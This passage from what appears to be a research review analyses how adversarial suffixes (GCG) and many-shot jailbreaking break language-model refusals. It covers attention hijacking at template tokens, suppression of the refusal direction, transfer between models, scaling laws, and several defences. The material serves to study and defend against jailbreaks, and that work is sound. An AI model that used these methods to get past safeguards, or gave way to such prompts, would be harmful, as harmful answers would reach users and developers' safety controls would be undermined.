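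The wording of a request still affects whether a suffix works. One of the researchers spent up to thirty seconds rephrasing each request on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all the rephrased requests then succeeded.

### A string computed from the weights

A suffix attack leaves the language model fixed, as the content-style causal model requires. It also preserves the content of the request, since gibberish gives the language model no new reason to help. It changes the request's text only if text placed after a request counts as part of it. But it clearly fails the requirement that the attacker choose the style independently of the weights. Zou and colleagues state on their project page that they use the network's weights to help choose the characters.

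A suffix therefore corresponds to the perturbation E, not to style, in the causal graph for images. This holds even if the attacker optimizes one suffix over many requests, because the suffix still depends on the model's weights.

The transfer results also suggest that suffixes are fitted to particular weights. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes on other models as the search went on. Success on those models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while $L$ on the source models kept slowly improving. They interpret this as overfitting. If a suffix worked by imitating a style that all the models had learned to associate with harmless requests, we would not expect further improvement on the source models to make it less effective on the others.

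Using a suffix on a different model complicates the argument, because the attacker optimized it on other weights, $\theta'$, and may know nothing about the target's $\theta$. But $\theta$ and $\theta'$ may still be dependent. Vicuna, the main source model in these experiments, learned from ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suspect that this is why the suffixes transferred so well to GPT-3.5. A causal graph would show this as a path between the two sets of weights, and the suffix would still depend indirectly on the target's weights.

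The match with E is not perfect, because Zhang and colleagues considered only imperceptible perturbations and a suffix is visible. Zou and colleagues point out that text has no real equivalent of an imperceptible change, because a reader can see any token that differs. They don't regard this as a weakness of the attack, since no added text should make a harmful answer acceptable. But we can't assume that a suffix leaves style unchanged, as Zhang and colleagues could for their image perturbations. Gibberish might work partly by changing the style of the prompt, for example by making it look unlike anything in the safety training data. Finding out whether it does requires evidence about what suffixes do inside a model.

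### The route through the template tokens

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied adversarial suffixes, mostly on Gemma2-2B, a small open chat model. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes, each for a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to get almost 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each response from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. They define a suffix's universality as the share of instructions on which it succeeds. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

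A suffix can influence the response only through attention. The response tokens could attend to the suffix directly, or the influence could pass through the last tokens of the chat template, which come between the suffix and the response. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked each route separately in every layer. When they stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly every attack failed. Blocking the direct route to the opening of the response only occasionally made a difference.

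Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether the attacks failed only because the model no longer produced the agreeable opening. They supplied the opening themselves and blocked the template route again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. Attacks with a supplied opening also worked better with a GCG suffix than with a meaningless one. A GCG suffix evidently does more than produce the opening that the search optimizes for.

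The blocking experiments show where the influence passes but not what it consists of. Patching, which means copying internal values from one run of the model into another, tests whether supplying that influence makes a failed attack succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues formed 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same instruction. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, without changing the failed prompt. This made the failed attack succeed in most pairs. Copying the outputs at the first few response tokens as well raised the success rate slightly.

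### The dominance score

To measure how far a suffix crowds out the request, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at the last template token, where the model is about to begin its response. In each layer, the attention output at that token is a vector $Y$, and it is the sum of a contribution $Y_i$ from each position $i$ up to that point. For a group of tokens $T$, such as the request or the suffix, the dominance score is

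$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\right) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

This is the share of the total that comes from $T$, measured along the direction of the total. The scores of all the groups add up to 1. Here is an example with invented numbers and vectors of only two components:

| Source | Contribution with a random suffix | Score | Contribution with an optimized suffix | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
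| Request | (2, 3) | 0.72 | (0, 1) | 0.10 |
| Suffix | (0, 1) | 0.16 | (3, 1) | 0.70 |
| Everything else | (1, 0) | 0.12 | (1, 0) | 0.20 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 1.00 | (4, 2) | 1.00 |

With the optimized suffix, for instance, the total has a squared length of $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$, and the suffix scores $(3 \times 4 + 1 \times 2)/20 = 0.70$. The request hasn't changed, but its share of the vector has fallen from more than half to a tenth.

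In one example from Gemma2, the contribution of the harmful instruction began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Hijacking alone would be compatible with a style reading, because any text at the end of a prompt is likely to attract some attention, and a formatting instruction should attract quite a lot. The comparison with other kinds of suffix is therefore the most important part of the study for the content-style model. Using 30 harmful instructions, the researchers compared GCG suffixes with random text, irrelevant sentences, formatting instructions such as a request for capital letters, forceful instructions to open with a greeting, and a handcrafted jailbreak that demands cooperation. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any of the others.

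Formatting instructions are style in the ordinary sense. If an optimized suffix were only a formatting instruction that people can't read, its dominance should have been about the same as theirs. But a factor of 1.5 is a difference of degree, and the score measures how much a suffix contributes, not what it contributes, so an unusually strong style cue could in principle produce the same score. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the directions that hijacking amplifies.

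Dominance also varies among GCG suffixes, and those with higher dominance tend to work more widely. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance in layer 20 was 0.55. The relationship also held among attacks that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of compliance. Stronger evidence of a causal role comes from an experiment in which Ben-Tov and colleagues made the search favour suffixes that attract more of this attention. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

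They turned the finding into a defence that requires no training. While the model processes a prompt, the defence ranks the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by their attention scores and shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size. It doesn't need to know whether the prompt contains a suffix, or where. They tested it on 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes, chosen so that about 60% succeeded without the defence:

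| Model | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) | Fall in general knowledge score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 0.6 |

The models lost at most 2.2 points on a test of open-ended instructions. The defence works only by limiting how much a few parts of the input can contribute just before the response. It does not change the prompt's wording or teach the model to ignore style. However, the attacks tested used existing suffixes, and an attacker who optimized against the defended model might find suffixes that spread their influence over more tokens.

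### What happens to the refusal direction

If a suffix displaces the request just before the response, the model's internal signal for refusal should weaken there. Arditi and colleagues looked for this in 2024, using one suffix and one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, and measured how closely the hidden state at the last token pointed along the refusal direction. The instructions scored high both alone and with a random suffix, but with the adversarial suffix the score fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

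The random suffixes show that adding just any text does not cause the drop. Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. With the adversarial suffix, these heads contributed far less, and their attention shifted from the instruction to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues later found the same shift with many more suffixes.

Arditi and colleagues note a conflicting result from another 2023 paper, also led by Andy Zou, which found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. Yin, Han and Li (2026) provide some support for this in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They collected 378 successful attacks on Llama-2-7B and 176 on Llama-3-8B, all for requests that the models refused when asked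 plainly. Under attack, one group of attention heads in the early layers contributed much less to refusal than usual, while another group in the middle layers stayed strongly active even though the model complied.

When Yin and colleagues suppressed just eight of the early heads while the models read plain harmful requests, attack success rose from 0% to over 95%. They note that this is enough to bypass refusal, but that real attacks may bypass it differently. Their collection also mixed GCG suffixes with many-shot prompts and rewordings, so we can't tell from it what is special about suffixes.

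The role-play prompts that Chowdhury and colleagues studied also interfered at the template tokens. So a readable story and an unreadable string seem to interfere at the same point, and we can't tell from the location of the failure whether style caused it.

### Which suffixes transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked what predicts whether a suffix will work beyond the request and the model that produced it. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. One of their measures, the suffix push, is how far a suffix moves the hidden state away from the refusal direction $r$:

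$$\Delta = h_{\text{request}} \cdot r - h_{\text{request+suffix}} \cdot r$$

If the first product is 8 and the second is 3, the push is 5. A push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 for Llama 3.2 and about 35 for Llama 2, with Qwen2.5 and Vicuna in between. How similar the new request was in meaning to the original mattered much less. Even by the more favourable of two measures, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds by less than 2, and similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variance.

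The content-style model also predicts the second result, because a style that disguises any request should work whatever the request is about. The result does rule out the idea that each suffix is fitted to a particular kind of content.

The evidence about transfer between models is more limited. Ball and colleagues tested one pair and found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked on Qwen2.5 more often than Qwen2.5 suffixes worked on Llama. The push predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes in the other direction to find any predictor.

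A large push might also merely indicate that the attack has worked, since a model about to comply has presumably stopped representing a refusal. To test this, Ball and colleagues changed the search to favour suffixes with a larger push. At the best setting, success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but at stronger settings it fell below 1.4%. They also had a model reword the requests. Rewordings that brought a request closer to the refusal direction made suffixes less successful, with correlations of −0.08 for Qwen2.5 and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Both interventions had the predicted effect, but it was small.

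### Suffixes that impose a format

The best evidence that suffixes act as style comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They had a model rewrite the responses to 1,000 harmless prompts, once as poems and once as structured lists of points. Then they optimized suffixes to produce each kind of response, without using any harmful requests or answers. They appended the suffixes to new harmless prompts, to see whether the format appeared, and to 520 harmful requests.

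Zhao and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They optimized suffixes on harmful requests and answers, then checked by hand whether they gave harmless responses a recognizable style. Some did, and the table includes two of them, marked "from harmful data". The storytelling suffix consists of vectors fed directly into the model and doesn't correspond to any text.

| Model | Suffix | Harmless responses in the format (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
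| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | Poem | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Structured list | 86.8 | 67.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Structured list | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Bullet points, from harmful data | 78.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Storytelling, from harmful data | 23.8 | 93.5 |

Some suffixes probably do exploit associations between style and harmlessness. The structured-list suffix is what a style reading predicts, since it specifies a format, comes from harmless data, and breaks refusal on two-thirds of harmful requests. It also fits Xiao and colleagues' results on style phrases in plain English, and Liu and colleagues' finding that training against format and vocabulary cues improved resistance to optimized suffixes.

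But the table also shows that a suffix can impose a style without breaking refusal. On Llama-2-7B, the poem suffix produced its format as reliably as the list suffix did but never broke refusal. The style reading could explain this if safety training tied refusal to some styles and not to others. The storytelling suffix is harder to explain, because it broke refusal on 93.5% of harmful requests but its supposed style appeared in only about a quarter of the harmless responses. Zhao and colleagues also concede that not all of their suffixes from harmful data produced a style they could recognize.

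Suffixes that have more control over the model's final hidden state tend to succeed more often. Zhao and colleagues compared that state for a request with a suffix to the states for the request alone and the suffix alone. With a vector version of the poem suffix, the combined state correlated at 0.95 with the request's state. With the list version, it correlated more strongly with the suffix's state, at 0.78. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' account, in which a suffix breaks refusal by displacing the request, regardless of the format it imposes.

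### Features that people cannot see

Hijacking describes how a suffix affects the computation, but it leaves open why such strings exist. Zhao and colleagues took their idea from work on images, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. There, a feature $f$ is any number computed from the input $x$, and the correct label $y$ is either 1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is clearly positive. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

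$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Suppose $f$ is also always 1 or −1 and agrees with the label for 90% of images. The average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is then $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, which makes the feature very useful. If an attacker can flip $f$ on any image with an invisible change, the worst-case average is −1, so the feature is not robust. Training a network only for accuracy does not penalize it for using this feature.

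Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They altered images very slightly so that a standard network put them in another class, labelled each image with that class, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the labels looked wrong. But the new network classified unaltered images well, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes. This also explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn many of the same invisible features. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all attacks work this way, and they cite one that Nakkiran constructed that uses no such features.

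For refusal, the corresponding idea is that safety training and ordinary chat data contain token patterns that predict whether a request is harmless but that no reader would notice. An optimized suffix would contain these patterns in concentrated form. Zou and colleagues mention non-robust features as a possible reason for transfer, and Zhao and colleagues mention them as a possibility beyond the formats they could recognize. Neither group tested the idea. One could test it by training a fresh model on requests for which an optimized suffix is the only clue to the right response, then checking whether the model can tell ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones.

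Non-robust features may be compatible with the original content-style model. Zhang and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues' experiment in support of their own theory, and their graph counts any predictive feature outside the content as style. Suffixes could be counted as style on the same grounds, but the theory would then lose most of its predictions about jailbreaks. A developer can use paraphrases that vary vocabulary, tone and layout to train a language model to ignore them, but no set of paraphrases will reliably vary features that nobody can identify. Classifying these features as style would make the theory harder to refute without making it more useful for building defences.

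### Transfer to newer models

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about transfer between models. If suffixes imitated a familiar harmless style, they should work on most models, since developers train on similar conversations. If they exploited accidents of one model's weights, they should hardly work on other models. If they exploited non-robust features that models share, they should transfer mostly among models with similar training.

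*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a pattern of the third kind. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, so the success rates may not carry over to jailbreaks. The researchers optimized GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on seven other models. Within the Qwen family, the suffixes succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time, and somewhat less often on a version of the largest model that reasons before answering. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded less than 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes optimized to work across tasks.

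This fits shared features better than a common style, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may simply have made their models more resistant to such strings. In that case, low transfer would be weak evidence of which features the models share. Optimizing a suffix directly on those models would help distinguish these explanations, but outsiders don't have the weights. The models tested also date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

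Tests on open models suggest that resistance has improved too. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), GCG succeeded about as often against Gemma and Llama-3.1 as asking with no attack. The paper says developers probably trained newer models against well-known attacks, but it cautions that its version of GCG stops early when progress stalls and that the method depends heavily on chance. Published success rates against one older model, Llama-2-7B, range from 23.7% to 88% on the same set of requests.

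A model's age is also not a good guide to how often suffixes work on it. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran standard GCG on three open models released in 2024, optimizing each suffix on one request. On average, a suffix worked on 35.1% of harmful instructions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 11.2% for Gemma2-2B and 2.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

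## Many-shot jailbreaking through long contexts

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real request at the end. Unlike GCG, whose suffixes often fail on other models, this attack doesn't need the model's weights or a long search. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tried it on five models from four developers. With more than about 128 examples in the prompt, all five almost always gave the harmful answer to yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits.

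A model without safety training wrote the example answers. Anil and colleagues shuffled the examples, laid them out like the turns of an ordinary chat and sent the whole conversation as a single prompt. They needed a programming interface for this, because chat websites don't let users insert an invented history. Here is how often Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to four kinds of request (%):

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
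| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The longest of these prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and success had not levelled off.

On HarmBench, the most successful earlier attack tried on Claude 2.0 was PAIR, the automated rewording method, which succeeded 2% of the time. A prompt with 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time. A model can evidently resist new wordings of a request and still be vulnerable to a long run of examples.

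### How success grows with the number of examples

Success rates reveal little when an attack almost never works, so Anil and colleagues also measured how probable a given harmful answer was. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, which falls as the answer becomes more likely, and averaged it over many requests. With $n$ examples in the prompt, it followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

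$C$ sets the starting height of the curve, the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is its floor. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept $\log C$ and slope $-\alpha$.

Suppose $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. With one example the quantity is 16, a probability of about one in nine million. With 256 examples it is $16/\sqrt{256} = 1$, a probability of about 37%. If a developer trains the model until $C$ doubles, the attacker needs four times as many examples, 1,024, to get back to 37%. If the developer could halve $\alpha$ instead, the attacker would need 65,536.

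Anil and colleagues found that safety training in effect raised $C$. During ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the curve's intercept rose, making harmful answers less likely with few examples, but the exponent did not fall. They then trained specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples and harmless final responses. Again the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed. They concluded that such training might be enough for a model with a limited context, but that an attacker could undo much of the improvement by combining the examples with another jailbreak. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, describes the training as merely delaying the jailbreak.

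The same kind of curve appeared with examples unrelated to safety, such as trivia and logic questions. Larger models tended to learn faster from examples and to need fewer of them before giving harmful answers. Both results suggest that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with harmful material.

The shape of the curve can't establish the mechanism, though, because very different mechanisms can produce power laws. Anil and colleagues derived a power law from a toy model in which a single attention head averages one summary vector per example and passes the average to the rest of the network. As $n$ grows, the average converges and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to $1/n$, so averaging alone produces a power law with an exponent of 1.

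Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of success. The probability of an answer several paragraphs long is a product of hundreds of factors, so any particular answer is extremely improbable. For the malicious requests, the negative log-likelihoods were in the hundreds. A fall from 500 to 450 might mean that the model has become more likely to comply, or partly that it has picked up the usual length and layout of the example answers. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the negative log-likelihood for Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as examples were added, while the attack success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. The problem is smaller for the yes-or-no questions, because their answers are so short that the likelihood is nearly the same as the success rate.

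### Examples carry information

A many-shot prompt ends with a request that the language model refuses when it is sent alone, without changing its wording. On a strict reading, the attack does not meet the content-style model's requirement that a jailbreak change the text of the request. One could count the examples as part of the request's style, as one could with a suffix. But the attack would then violate the requirement that it add no information relevant to the right response, because the examples, unlike a gibberish suffix, do add such information.

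Giving examples is an ordinary way to tell a model what to do. After a list of English words with their French translations, the right response to "cheese" is "fromage". Without the list, the right response might be to ask what the user wants. The examples change the right response by showing how the assistant behaves in the conversation, and two hundred harmful answers in a prompt work the same way.

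Pretraining taught the language model to predict text, and a transcript in which an assistant has answered two hundred harmful questions will probably continue with another answer, so the examples are highly relevant to prediction. A defender of the content-style model could object that no number of bad examples makes a harmful answer right, which is true if "right" means what the developer wants. Developers want the language model to learn its task from the examples, but not to learn from them whether to refuse. It would learn both from what the examples mean, so a language model that had learned to ignore wording would still have to separate the two.

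Anil and colleagues changed the format of the fake conversation by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". This should have weakened the attack if it depended on the look of a chat, but the exponent hardly changed and the attack became somewhat more effective overall. They suggest that the new formats are less like the conversations in the safety training data. If so, style affects the intercept, but adding examples still strengthens the attack at about the same rate.

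The model also learned new labels over the first few exchanges. When Anil and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", the hidden states at those words came to resemble those at the real labels.

The topics of the examples also matter. When the target requests were about deception, examples about discrimination alone did not work, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as the standard attack. This is what we would expect if the model were inferring something about the assistant. An assistant that has answered many kinds of harmful questions will probably answer the next one, whereas discriminatory remarks may reflect only one particular fault.

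### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem makes the idea of inference precise. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as uncertain about which of several tasks it faces, or in this case which kind of assistant it is supposed to be. Each example shifts probability towards the kinds of assistant that would have produced it. With two possibilities, the probability of the next example after $n$ examples is

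$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\kappa n + 1} + \rho_- P_-^{\kappa n + 1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\kappa n} + \rho_- P_-^{\kappa n}}$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the behaviour that the examples show, and $P_+$ is the probability of such an example if that behaviour is the right one. $\rho_-$ and $P_-$ are the same quantities for the alternative. The number $\kappa$ allows for examples that teach the model more or less than one full update each. The odds in favour of the demonstrated behaviour are simpler:

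$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-} \left(\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)^{\kappa n}$$

Let the demonstrated behaviour be "answers everything" and the alternative "refuses harmful requests". Suppose the prior odds of "answers everything" are one to a million, each example is four times as likely under the first behaviour as under the second, and $\kappa = 1$. Each example multiplies the odds by 4, and $4^{10}$ is slightly over a million, so ten examples bring the odds to about even. The last column shows what happens if further safety training lowers the prior odds by a factor of a thousand.

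| Examples | Odds of "answers everything" | Odds after further safety training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000,000 |
| 5 | 1 to 977 | 1 to 976,563 |
| 10 | 1.05 to 1 | 1 to 954 |
| 15 | 1,074 to 1 | 1.07 to 1 |

After training lowers the prior, the model is a thousand times less likely to comply with a single request, but the attacker needs only five more examples to offset this reduction. The training therefore does little against a long prompt.

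Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian formula with the power law, a variant of the power law with an extra parameter, and a logistic curve. They trained small models on artificial data, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula had the smallest average error, at 4.9% of the mean value, compared with 6.2% for the power law. They then fitted complete curves for seven chat models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average error was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula, 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for the logistic curve. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Since formulas with no Bayesian assumptions fit just as well, Arora and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning.

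The formula is useful because its parameters can be interpreted. When Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the developer's instruction tuning, the tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behaviours, but enough examples still made the harmful behaviour nearly certain. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding that training moves the start of the curve. However, the pattern does not hold for all training. In the experiments on artificial data, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs also changed the probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, and all of the formulas fitted worse as training continued.

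The simplest Bayesian model, in which each example multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor, also doesn't fit the Claude 2.0 results very well. For deception, the odds grew by about 13% per example between 8 and 32 examples, but by only about 1.4% per example between 32 and 205. This slowdown could occur because some requests need fewer examples than others and succeed first, or because the success rate has a ceiling below 100%. Either way, each real example multiplied the odds by far less than the fourfold factor in the table, which is why the attack took hundreds of them.

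### Does reading examples amount to training on them?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* that processing $N$ harmful examples is equivalent to fine-tuning the model on them. If that were literally true, many-shot jailbreaking would belong with attacks that change the weights, even though the model's actual weights stay fixed and the effect ends with the conversation.

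They first took harmful and harmless prompts without any examples and found the two directions along which the hidden states varied most. These directions separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Then they put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and plotted the hidden state at the last token along the same directions. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this state moved from among the harmful prompts with 1 example to among the harmless ones with 16, and the states for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in between, in order.

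The drift is evidence about what the attack does inside the model, but it doesn't favour the fine-tuning explanation over the alternatives, because a model updating its odds example by example should drift in the same way. It also doesn't show that the model stopped recognizing the request as harmful, because a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may partly reflect the decision to refuse, as with the refusal direction.

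The case for fine-tuning therefore rests on a derivation. It starts from the hidden state $Z(x; \theta)$ for a request $x$ and weights $\theta$, and writes the state after $N$ examples as

$$Z_N(x) := Z(x;\, \theta - \eta\,\bar{g}), \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on example $i$, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce that loss, and $\eta$ is the step size. $Z(x;\, \theta - \eta\,\bar{g})$ is the hidden state of the model after one step of fine-tuning on the examples. The rest of the derivation approximates this state and concludes that it has moved in the direction that fine-tuning would move it. But the colon before the equals sign marks the equation as a definition, so the derivation assumes that context acts like a gradient step, which is what it needs to show.

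Chen and colleagues support the assumption with an earlier result about how context affects a layer. The algebra behind that result is sound, but it proves much less. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by 3, and that the context changes the input from 2 to 3. The output rises from 6 to 9. One can equally say that the input stayed at 2 and the weight rose to 4.5. For vectors, where the context adds $d$ to an input $a$, the same trick gives

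$$W(a + d) = \left(W + \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\right) a$$

This rewriting works for any context, even a shopping list. It involves no training loss, so it gives no reason to think that the apparent change in weights matches the one that fine-tuning on harmful answers would make. The apparent change also depends on the request, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of weights for all requests. If the input had been 4 and the context had again added 1, the weight would seem to have risen to 3.75.

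The derivation also has trouble explaining why the drift grows with the number of examples, which is what it was meant to explain. It divides the sum of the gradients by $N$, so only their average matters. If the examples are similar, sixteen of them have about the same average gradient as one, and the formula predicts roughly the same shift for both. For the drift to grow with the number of examples, the step size $\eta$ would have to grow too, and the derivation gives no reason why it should. A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same sixteen examples and check whether its hidden states move in the same direction as the prompt moves them.

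### A safety example after the request

Chen and colleagues built a defence on this theory. They add one fixed example of an assistant refusing a harmful request, and they place it after the user's request. On HarmBench, with 32 harmful examples in the prompt, attack success fell from 63.5% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose, and scores on general tests fell by less than a point. (The baselines are a little uncertain. For undefended Qwen2.5-7B with 32 examples, the paper gives 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another.)

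They explain the result as two opposite shifts in the request's hidden state, one from the harmful examples and one from the safety example. This can't be right as stated, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a safety example placed after the request can't change the request's hidden states. It can affect only the positions that follow, including those where the response begins, so the defence must work there. Suffixes and role-play interfere with refusal in the same region.

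The effect of position points the same way. Chen and colleagues put the same safety example in three places in the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Place of the safety example | Attack success rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63.5 |
| Before the harmful examples | 58.0 |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5 |
| After the request | 4.2 |

One refusal at the end outweighs 32 harmful answers, but the same refusal at the beginning has almost no effect. If the examples acted as small steps that add up, their order should make little difference. The Bayesian formula doesn't explain the effect either, because multiplying the same factors in another order gives the same odds. The model may give most weight to recent text, or it may treat a refusal just before its own turn as the start of its answer.

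Anil and colleagues' tests of prompt defences fit this pattern. With 205 harmful examples, placing 20 examples of refusal at the beginning reduced the attack's success rate on deceptive requests only from 61% to 54%. Warnings both before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. They did not test the two warnings separately, but Chen and colleagues' results make it likely that the later one caused the drop.

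### Harmless and meaningless filler

The Bayesian and fine-tuning accounts both hold that the harmful content of the examples matters. Kim and colleagues argue that this content matters little and that the attack's success depends mainly on prompt length. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with various kinds of text, ended each with one of 50 harmful requests, and tested models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

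Ordinary questions with harmless answers did about as well as harmful examples, and better on the Llama models. So did one example repeated hundreds of times. Essays by the investor Paul Graham worked better than harmful examples on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model. Even lorem ipsum, meaningless Latin-like placeholder text, matched or beat the harmful examples on the Llama models. When Kim and colleagues filled the same space with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones, success depended mainly on the number of tokens.

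If these results held generally, they would change the verdict on the content-style model. Lorem ipsum contains no information about how an assistant behaves, so a jailbreak that worked through lorem ipsum alone would preserve the content and add only length, which one could reasonably classify as style.

But in the main comparisons, every prompt also opened with an adversarial instruction telling the model to set its restrictions aside. Kim and colleagues chose this instruction because it made the patterns clearest. When they instead told the models to be a helpful assistant, the models mostly resisted, even with harmful examples in the prompt, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. The main experiments therefore measured how filler affects a jailbreak that was already in the prompt and that contained plenty of information about how the assistant should behave.

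Success peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the limit. More evidence or more training steps should have produced a steady rise. If the opening instruction caused most of the success, its influence may have faded as more text came between it and the request. The rise at the end may reflect a general loss of reliability. Arora and colleagues found that many models deteriorate near the end of their context, and left out the last 10% for that reason.

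Safety training further complicates the comparison because the developer of Llama 3.1 had already trained it against many-shot attacks. Long runs of harmful answers might therefore have triggered refusals that essays did not. When Kim and colleagues tested the version of Llama-3.1-8B from before instruction tuning, harmful examples raised attack success much more than harmless ones did, as expected. Both prompts were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. Compared with that version, the instruction-tuned model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable after harmless ones.

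Results from Claude 2.0 are also evidence that length is not the whole explanation. In the deception test, examples about discrimination failed where varied examples succeeded, although the format was the same and the number of examples was similar. Kim and colleagues found no such advantage for varied topics. They suggest the results may differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues used examples from a model without safety training.

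A clean comparison would use a neutral instruction and hold fixed the model, the final requests, the total length, the role labels, and the number and size of the turns. Only the example answers would vary. The assistant would comply with harmful questions in one version, refuse the same questions in another, and answer harmless ones in a third. A prompt with no examples would serve as the baseline, and the test would include models from before and after safety training. If only length matters, all three long prompts should raise success equally. If the model is inferring how the assistant behaves, examples of compliance should raise success and refusals should lower it. Anil and colleagues' likelihood tests with different kinds of examples don't settle this, because they scored the kind of answer each set of examples showed.

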